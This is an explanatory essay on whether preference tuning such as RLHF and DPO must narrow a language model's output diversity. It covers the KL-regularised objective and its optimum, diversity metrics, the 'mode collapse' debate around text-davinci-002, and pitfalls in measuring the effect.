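# Whether preference tuning must reduce the diversity of a language model's outputs, and what the loss means for exploration in reinforcement learning

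## How preference tuning works and how the loss of diversity was noticed

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. It is a large part of how a program that continues text becomes an assistant such as ChatGPT. It also seems to make the model's answers less varied. When a tuned model is asked the same question many times, its answers tend to resemble one another, while the original model would have given many different ones. Researchers disagree about whether every form of preference tuning must have this effect or only the forms now in use. The answer matters to anyone who wants more than one idea for a story, and it matters for reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a good output only if the model produces it at some point.

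### From a base model to a tuned one

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which for Meta's LLaMA models means about 32,000 tokens. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

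$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Each answer is a single draw from this distribution, so a user who asks once cannot tell whether it is broad or narrow. The temperature setting changes how the software draws. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and higher ones spread the draws more evenly across tokens.

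Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text by raising the probability it gives to each next token. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that this amounts to minimising the divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. This objective favours diversity, because if a sentence ends in twenty ways in the training text, a model that puts all its probability on one ending scores badly. But the objective has little to do with what a user wants, and base models often ramble or answer a question with more questions.

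OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern for closing that gap, with GPT-3 as the base model. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and training raises the probability of those answers. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and there is much less of it. SFT can therefore narrow a model too if the examples are all written in the same style.

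Next, people compare outputs from the model, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the comparisons. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

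The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Left to itself, this last step would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Written out, training tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference:

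$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective with β = 0.05, a value taken from earlier work.

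Suppose the reference model divides its probability equally among sixteen good answers and the tuned model always gives the same one of them. The KL divergence is log 16, or about 2.8, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.14 units of reward. If the tuned model instead always gave an answer that the reference model produces once in a million draws, the penalty would be about 0.69. The penalty therefore discourages answers the reference model hardly ever gives much more than it discourages dropping fifteen good alternatives. The reward term scores one answer at a time, so a set of sixteen different answers earns nothing extra for being different. Any pressure towards variety has to come from the KL term, which pulls the tuned model towards the reference model's variety, however much or little that is.

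Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as a reformulation of the objective. For each pair, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

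where σ is the same S-shaped function that appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. In effect DPO reads a score off the language model itself, from how far each answer's probability has moved relative to the reference, and widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. In its basic form it works on a fixed set of pairs, so the model never samples new answers during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Nobody compares two outputs, so RLVR is not preference tuning. But it often comes after preference tuning, and so starts from whatever range of outputs the earlier stages left. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the order of stages has changed. In 2022 and 2023 the recipe ran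 from SFT to a reward model to reinforcement learning. Open recipes of 2024, such as those for Llama 3 and Tülu 3, went from SFT to DPO to RLVR. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central, and by 2026 recipes had split up into many specialist models. A released model may have gone through half a dozen stages, any of which could have narrowed its range of outputs.

### Putting a number on variety

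The most direct measure of spread is entropy:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and one with sixteen equally likely answers has an entropy of 4 bits. Researchers can't sum over every possible answer, so they estimate entropy from samples or compute it one token at a time. Either way, entropy treats "Buy a piano" and "Get yourself a piano" as unrelated outcomes. Other measures therefore compare sampled answers with one another.

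Distinct n-grams are the different sequences of n tokens in a set of answers. Kirk and colleagues average over lengths one to five, with a correction because a plain count favours short outputs. For embedding distance, a second network turns each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. For contradiction, a classifier judges whether one answer contradicts or implies another, and the set is more diverse if it has more contradictions and fewer implications. The Vendi score is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between all $n$ answers, divided by $n$. It is an effective number of different answers, from 1 when all are identical to $n$ when no two have anything in common.

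For example, a model might be asked sixteen times before tuning and sixteen times after, "Should my daughter start on the piano or the guitar?" Before tuning, twelve answers recommend the piano and four the guitar. After tuning, all sixteen recommend the piano, still in different words. For simplicity, we give two answers a similarity of 1 if they recommend the same instrument and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
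|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | high | about as high |
| Entropy of the recommendation | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Embedding distance | 0.4 | 0 |
| Contradicting pairs, out of 120 | 48 | 0 |
| Vendi score | 1.75 | 1 |

A researcher who looked only at wording would report no loss of diversity here. Conversely, a model can settle into one phrasing while still recommending both instruments. Kirk and colleagues warn that most of these measures vary with output length, which complicates comparisons because RLHF models tend to write longer outputs.

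All of this concerns per-input diversity, which is the variety among several answers to one prompt. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to many prompts, with one answer taken from each. A model that gives a single fixed but apt reply to each question has no per-input diversity but plenty across inputs. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, described the opposite case to other researchers. An OpenAI model had trained for too long against a reward for positive sentiment, and its continuations ended up at a wedding party almost regardless of the story it was given, though the events leading there could differ between samples from the same prompt.

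### A post about the wrong method

Kirk and colleagues credit two earlier papers, from 2021 and 2022, with finding less varied outputs after RLHF in particular settings. The post *Mysteries of mode collapse* made the effect a common topic. A researcher writing as janus published it in November 2022, after doing the work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that often ended up producing only a few types of image.

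janus compared two models that OpenAI offered to developers: davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, a version for following instructions. To the question "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave much the same reply on draw after draw at temperature 1, namely that there is no one answer. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. The base model's replies went in all directions.

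When the prompt called for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002 put far more probability on 97 than on any other number. With other prompts, the most likely number changed, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%. An even spread over 101 integers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. With 70% on one number and the rest spread evenly, the entropy drops to 2.9 bits. OpenAI almost certainly didn't want this, since a rater has no reason to think 97 is a better random number than 58.

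The tuned model ranked the numbers differently from the base model. Changing the temperature cannot do that, so the tuned model was not simply behaving like the base model at a lower temperature, as some readers had suggested. When janus raised the temperature to 1.4, little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the stock reply. When janus edited replies halfway through and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same closing sentence. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly even spread of random numbers, so it could still produce varied output, even though it did not in the usual question-and-answer format.

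The post's evidence is a case study of two models, using prompts that janus picked because they were striking. A reader who reran the bare question about bugs found that a plain yes got about half the probability and the "there is no simple answer" opening got about 36%. That is still a lot for a silly reply, but less than the post suggests.

The bigger problem was the cause the post named. Its original title ended in "due to RLHF", but janus then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus added a correction at the top of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, shortened the title and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to the correction, janus had talked about the model's behaviour with dozens of people for months, and none of them had questioned whether it was trained with RLHF.

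OpenAI soon documented that it had trained the model with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. FeedME uses human ratings only to choose the examples to imitate. OpenAI trained the next model in the series, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also reports. So the most famous example of collapse "due to RLHF" came from a model trained without reinforcement learning or a KL penalty.

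This doesn't rule out RLHF as an indirect cause. In the discussion below the *Update*, a reader passed on an answer from Jan Leike of OpenAI, who said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had lost diversity under RLHF, FeedME could have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate their narrow outputs. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained them. The outputs of text-davinci-002 are consistent with at least three explanations: supervised fine-tuning narrowed them, the raters' choice of examples narrowed them, or the model inherited the narrowness of another model. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, adjusting β can't help if the model's training didn't use it.

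A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003 on similar prompts and found that the fixation on 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model, davinci, did not have consistently higher entropy, and it reproduced another of janus's examples, a comic story in which the narrator keeps walking out. The post argues that RLHF might even preserve diversity, because the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to its starting point and ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Four prompts are too few to settle this, and a later note in the post acknowledges that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows lower entropy after RLHF.

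One commenter thought the follow-up should not have measured diversity by entropy over the next token. In his experience, text-davinci-003 was much harder to steer away from one kind of cheerful verse than text-davinci-002, and next-token entropy can fail to detect this. A model may have many options at each word and still end every story the same way, for example with a wedding. He suggested comparing embeddings of whole outputs. The follow-up's author had already tried that and given up because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

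Released models could not resolve this dispute, because OpenAI had changed several things between versions and published few details. People have continued to blame RLHF anyway. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a later summary on the essayist Gwern's website, presents the loss of diversity as a side effect of preference learning. It also notes that the source is hard to identify, because so many developers train on text from ChatGPT that even models without any RLHF of their own can become less diverse.

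To identify reliably which stage of training reduces diversity, researchers have to train models from a known starting point, one stage at a time, and measure diversity after each. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* does this, and says the loss had until then been "a well-known anecdotal observation". Kirk and colleagues did the same in controlled experiments with SFT and RLHF, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They found a trade-off between diversity and performance on new inputs, but were unsure whether it is fundamental to fine-tuning with RLHF or a deficiency of current methods. They suspected that it is both, and that there is some frontier beyond which more of one must mean less of the other, which existing methods have not yet reached.

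## What it would mean for the loss to be necessary, and how one could tell

People who call the loss of diversity "fundamental" may mean any of four things:

- Removing bad outputs removes some variety.
- The usual training objective favours a narrow range of outputs.
- No method can keep more diversity among acceptable outputs at the same level of alignment.
- Methods that keep more diversity exist, but they cost too much to use.

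The loss of diversity is necessary only if no method can do better. Hardly anyone minds losing the variety that came from bad outputs. If one objective favours narrow outputs, developers can look for another, and a method that is too expensive today may become cheaper.

### Ten kinds of answer

Suppose a base model gives ten kinds of answer to a prompt, each 10% of the time, and six of them are bad. An aligned model has to stop giving those six. If the four good kinds keep equal shares, each rises to 25%, and the entropy falls from 3.32 bits to 2, so alignment requires a loss of 1.32 bits. But if the tuned model gives the same good kind every time, the entropy falls to zero. The other 2 bits are lost by dropping three good kinds of answer, not by removing bad ones.

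A crude method can remove the bad answers and keep all four good kinds. A developer draws an answer from the base model, checks it, and draws again if it is bad. The answers that pass are split equally among the four kinds, and each takes 2.5 draws on average. If only one base-model answer in a thousand were good, each would take a thousand draws on average, which would be too much computation for a busy service. Diversity would then be lost because preserving it was impractical, even though it was possible. The method also needs a check that can tell good answers from bad ones, which is easier to build for arithmetic than for advice.

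### The argument from conservation of probability

A simple argument for necessity has two premises: preference tuning must raise the probability of preferred outputs, and probabilities add up to 1. Other outputs must therefore lose as much probability as the preferred ones gain, so variety must fall.

The second premise is true by arithmetic, but the first can be false. DPO, for example, only has to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth of its original value, the DPO loss still falls, even though both answers are now less likely. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work on this effect, known as likelihood displacement, in which probability moves to unintended outputs.

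The more serious problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow even when both premises hold. The effect on variety depends on which outputs lose probability and which gain it. Suppose a base model gives one bad answer 91% of the time and nine good answers 1% of the time each. Its entropy is 0.72 bits. If training removes the bad answer and divides its probability equally among the good ones, the outputs become more varied, and the entropy rises to 3.17 bits.

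Useful variety can also rise in real models after preference tuning. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of some input data and let them write any program that would process it. On measures that ignore quality, preference-tuned models were often less diverse than base or SFT models. When the researchers gave credit only for programs that ran without errors, the preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity.

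One could repair the argument by adding the premise that alignment also ranks the good outputs and requires the model to give the top one. This premise is much more controversial than the arithmetic.

### Reliability

Safety is a better reason to want narrow outputs. A harmful output with a probability of 0.0001 will probably not turn up in a test of a few hundred answers, but a service that gives a million answers will produce it about 100 times. And if a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Developers therefore want no diversity in whether a model refuses such requests.

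Small risks also add up within a single answer. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer bad, a 200-token answer will be bad about 18% of the time. Concentrating probability on the likeliest tokens is an easy way to reduce this risk, but it removes good alternatives along with bad ones.

Reliability is a strong reason to remove bad outputs thoroughly, but it is not in itself a reason to keep only one of four good kinds of answer. A model can refuse every time and still vary its wording. Reliability justifies removing good outputs only when training can't separate them from bad ones. For example, the reward model might score two of the four good kinds the same as dangerous outputs, and a cautious developer would then remove those two kinds as well. The loss is necessary for safety with that reward model, but it might disappear with a better one. So anyone who says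 the loss is necessary should also say what they are holding fixed, such as the reward model, the data or the computing budget.

### Should a model give only its best answer?

Tomasz Korbak and Robert Kirk disagreed about the missing premise in an online discussion of reinforcement learning for language models. Korbak had argued that people would not want a model to give only one answer, even if the reward captured their preferences perfectly and that answer was the best. In his view, a language model is meant to capture a varied distribution of texts, while a policy in reinforcement learning is meant to choose the best action. He also had a formal result about the KL penalty, which makes the target of training a whole distribution.

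Kirk, who later led the experiments presented at ICLR, asked about models that query a search engine or hold a conversation, where choosing the best action seems right. Korbak replied that the difference was mostly philosophical and depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. He suggested that staying close to human text might be valuable in itself for a conversational source of knowledge.

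Kirk still disagreed, at least where language models serve as a stand-in for future systems that act like agents. He accepted that collapse onto a bad output is harmful, and that collapse during training often stalls learning because it makes exploration less likely. But he did not think these objections applied to collapse onto the optimal output. He replied that people who think diversity is important should put it in the objective or the algorithm. Another participant suggested doing this by rewarding an answer for solving the problem given that the previous attempts have failed. An answer then earns less the more it resembles the earlier ones.

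Kirk's reply seems right to me as a rule for designing objectives, but it leaves open what people want from a model. Suppose each of the four good kinds of answer suits a quarter of users, and the model can't tell which user it is talking to. If users read one answer, a model that always gives the same kind succeeds 25% of the time, and so does a model that gives all four equally often. If they read four answers, the fixed model still succeeds 25% of the time, while four random draws from the varied model succeed 68% of the time. Variety doesn't lower the success rate in either case, but an objective that scores single answers doesn't reward it.

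Now suppose 40% of users want the first kind and 20% want each of the others. Among people who read one answer, the fixed model succeeds with 40% and the equal mixture still succeeds with only 25%. If alignment means satisfying as many of these readers as possible, some loss of diversity is necessary unless the model can find out what each user wants. But the fixed model is less aligned if alignment means giving each person a useful set of answers. So whether the strong claim of necessity is true can depend on how alignment is defined.

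Which definition fits depends partly on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight types in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so it calls for no variety. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and rolling an imaginary die calls for different numbers. A maths problem allows different methods but only one result, and designing a comfortable, energy-efficient room allows different solutions. Responses can also take different factual perspectives on why Newton is famous, use different creative elements in a riddle, or give different opinions about Mother's Day gifts.

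The researchers asked 22 people whether the answers in 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half of them saw a definition of meaningful difference for the type of request and half did not, and the majority votes of the two groups agreed closely. Judgements by language models given the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes of the group that had not seen them. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary differences. The study left out maths problems because the annotators did not know enough mathematics.

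Jain and colleagues then used prompts that named the kind of variety each request called for. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity led to about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the more specific prompts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave only one. When they measured GPT-4o's diversity by vocabulary and its quality by reward-model scores, they found a large trade-off between the two. The trade-off almost vanished with measures suited to each task, though it stayed more noticeable for open-weight models. Some of the reported trade-off may therefore come from poor measurement. However, the same definitions shaped both the specific prompts and the diversity score, which favours those prompts, and a five-point scale for quality can hide small losses.

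### Five tests

| Test | Favours necessity | Favours an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Compare methods at equal quality | All methods lose about the same diversity | One method keeps more |
| Trace a frontier of quality and diversity | Different methods end up on the same curve | A new method gets beyond the curve |
| Vary the method and the data separately | The loss stays the same at equal quality | The loss shrinks when one of them changes |
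| Measure diversity among good outputs only | It falls under every method as alignment improves | It holds steady, or falls only under some methods |
| Ask for variety in the prompt | More variety always brings lower quality | Other good answers return at the same quality |

If one method keeps more diversity at equal quality, it refutes the claim that no method can, at least for that task. Failed attempts make the claim more plausible but can't prove it, because another method might succeed. Proving it takes a mathematical argument, which covers only the situations that meet its assumptions.

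Comparing diversity at equal quality requires two models with about the same score. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an example with sixteen stories written for one title. A model trained with the paper's method, DivPO, used almost twice as many different words as a DPO model, and their average reward-model scores were similar. The example covers only one title, and stories with the same reward-model score may not be equally good.

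Methods rarely reach exactly the same quality, so it is often better to trace each method's frontier by varying a setting that trades diversity against quality, such as the threshold in DivPO, and plotting the results. The choice of measures affects which method looks best. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) pairs each of eleven diversity measures with each of two quality measures, giving 22 plots. Its method beats the alternatives in all the plots of differences in meaning but only in most of the plots of differences in wording.

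Method and data are hard to vary separately. Karouzos and colleagues compared two lines of Olmo 3, a family of models with open weights and data. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of data, because SFT for the Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT model and so inherits any loss of diversity in that model.

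Kirk and colleagues varied the method instead. Without any reinforcement learning, they drew sixteen answers from the SFT model and kept the one that scored highest on the reward model used for RLHF. On two of three measures, across-input diversity was about as high as for SFT or higher, while RLHF reduced it. The reward model alone therefore does not explain that reduction.

Measuring diversity among good outputs comes closest to the strong claim, but researchers do it in different ways. Shypula and colleagues score a pair of stories $g$ and $g'$ as

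$$V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

where $V$ is quality from 0 to 1 and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is similarity from 0 to 1. The table below applies this to the ten kinds of answer, with a quality of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, and with similarity scored as in the piano example.

| Average difference between two answers | Base model | Four good kinds | Two good kinds | One good kind |
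|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, ignoring quality | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Good answers only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All answers, with the formula above | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

The measure that ignores quality falls when bad answers disappear, so it makes harmless changes look like losses. The formula gives a model with two good kinds of answer four times the base model's score, although half of the good kinds have gone. It sensibly measures how much useful variety someone gets from a fixed number of draws, but it doesn't show whether tuning has removed good answers. Researchers have to compare good answers with one another to find that out. When Shypula and colleagues did this for programs, the preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied in meaning, but those models scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

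Filtering for correct answers has its own drawback, because it can leave different problems for different models. Karouzos and colleagues could measure diversity among correct answers only on problems where at least two of sixteen answers were correct, which a weak model rarely manages on hard problems. The share of the diversity loss that came from removing errors also varied widely between tasks in their results.

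Prompting can show whether a tuned model can still produce other good answers. If a new prompt recovers them at the same quality, the tuned model with that prompt is already a method that keeps more diversity. If it doesn't, alignment may have required their removal or training may have removed them needlessly, so the failure is weak evidence that the loss was necessary.

The evidence that the loss is necessary is weaker still if researchers have tried only one remedy. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p, found that answers stayed very similar, and concluded that the solution had to come from training. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies, and that Jiang and colleagues had not shown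 that any change in training works. The same objection applies to Karouzos and colleagues, who stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, found that diversity did not recover, and concluded that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors on twelve topics and tried five rewordings of the request. The most effective rewording, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective number of dimensions that the pooled answers occupied in embedding space from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the researchers did not settle whether quality held up. Without clear evidence of more ideas, this is not yet the recovery of diversity that would suggest the loss is an artefact.

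### What can distort the results

Most diversity measures vary with output length, as Kirk and colleagues warned. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), plain n-gram scores fell sharply as length increased, even when every sentence came from one fixed distribution. According to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), no reliable conclusion is possible without taking length into account. Methods meant to protect diversity can also change length. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), Llama-8B's average response length fell from about 123 to 111 after training with DivPO.

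Entropy has a similar problem. A model that writes 50 tokens with 1 bit of entropy each has 50 bits in total, while one that writes 200 tokens with 0.4 bits each has 80. The second model is less varied per token and more varied per answer. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, therefore separate uncertainty about the length $N$ from uncertainty about the text $Y$ at a given length:

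$$H(N,Y\mid X)=H(N\mid X)+H(Y\mid N,X)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt. In the experiments, fine-tuning generally lowered entropy both per token and per answer, but by very different amounts on different tasks. In base models, longer answers often had less entropy per token, and fine-tuning mostly shifted this relationship in the opposite direction. Comparing base and fine-tuned models on short answers can therefore give a different result from comparing them on long ones.

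Temperature also affects comparisons between models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. At 0.6, an 80/20 choice between two tokens becomes 91/9. Using one temperature for every model is simple, but it doesn't make their outputs equal in quality. When Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature, their quality-weighted score was lower at both extremes, because low temperatures produce repetitive programs and high temperatures produce programs that fail. It is fairer to try several temperatures for each model and compare the results at equal quality.

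Finally, different measures of diversity can give different results for the same outputs. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the n-gram diversity score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity as measured by n-grams and embeddings, but made no meaningful difference to contradictions between outputs.

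A similarity score also needs a baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and their baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues had tested for convergence still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

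Even that baseline uses answers from models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing so may have lost diversity or be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts for comparison, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

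## Theory: what the training objective asks for

A training objective scores every possible output distribution, and the one with the highest score is the target. If the target is narrow, better optimisation makes the model narrower, and more computing power won't help. Researchers can calculate the target without training a model, so they can use theory to separate the effects of the objective from those of faults in training.

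### Reward without a penalty

Suppose training maximises the expected reward and nothing else. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. If one answer scores 1.00 and three others score 0.99, the best distribution gives those three zero probability. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them is optimal, so with two tied answers, 99/1 is as good as 50/50.

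Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and faulty rewards. Poor exploration doesn't cause it, because the optimum would be the same even if training sampled evenly from all possible texts. A faulty reward doesn't cause it either, because a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would still have a highest value. They also cite reports that models trained this way lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue, story writing and code generation.

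On the point that divided Korbak and Kirk, the paper concedes that people who want a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. It gives two reasons to keep a full distribution even then. First, the spread of a model's probabilities measures its uncertainty, which is useful when mistakes have serious consequences. Second, a model's most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw many answers and compare them can do better.

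### What the KL penalty changes

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective given earlier is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a proper distribution:

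$$G_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,G_\beta)+\beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $G_\beta$ is the only optimum.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by a factor for how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the evidence, and $G_\beta$ is the posterior, which reinforcement learning approximates. On this reading, the penalty makes the target a whole distribution rather than a single best answer, in addition to keeping training stable.

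It also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. If a chatbot must never swear, developers can choose a target that gives zero probability to every answer that contains a curse and keeps the others in their original proportions. The crude method described earlier, which draws again whenever an answer is bad, samples from a target of this form.

DPO also follows from the formula for $G_\beta$. Solving the formula for the reward gives $R(y)=\beta\log\big(G_\beta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with $Z$ cancels, and fitting the rest to people's choices gives the DPO loss. With unlimited comparisons and a perfect fit, DPO would have the same target as RLHF. With a limited set of pairs, the loss only weakly constrains the probabilities of answers outside the set, so the likelihood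 displacement described earlier can occur.

### How narrow the target is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper published at ICLR in 2026, compare the probabilities of two outputs, $a$ and $b$, at the optimum. $Z$ cancels again, which leaves

$$\frac{G_\beta(a)}{G_\beta(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

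If the reference model gives both outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, at β = 0.05. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means only about 52.5% of raters would prefer the higher-reward output.

The ten equally common kinds of answer discussed earlier show how this affects a whole distribution. Suppose one good kind has a reward of 1, the other three good kinds have 0.9, and the six bad kinds have 0.

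| β | Best kind | Each other good kind | All six bad kinds together | Entropy among good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 15% | 37% | 2.00 bits |
| 0.2 | 35% | 21% | 1.4% | 1.96 bits |
| 0.05 | 71% | 10% | almost 0 | 1.32 bits |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0.002 bits |

A large β keeps all four good kinds but also many bad answers. Lowering β removes the bad answers, but eventually most of the useful variety too. In this example β = 0.2 works fairly well, because the reward gap between good and bad answers is ten times the gaps among the good kinds. If the rewards for good answers varied as much as the gap between good and bad, no value of β would remove the bad answers and keep the variety. The formula depends only on the rewards divided by β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A published value of β therefore means little without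 the scale of the rewards.

When two answers earn the same reward, however, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model. This applies to correct answers in RLVR, which usually all earn 1, while incorrect answers earn 0. If the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their ratio at the optimum is 9 for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering the penalty therefore can't raise the share of the rare answer relative to the common one, even with perfect exploration.

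That is a limitation but not a collapse, since the two correct answers have an entropy of 0.47 bits both before training and at the optimum. The objective preserves any narrowness that SFT left in the reference model but doesn't add to it. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" describes the case of unequal rewards much better than that of equal rewards.

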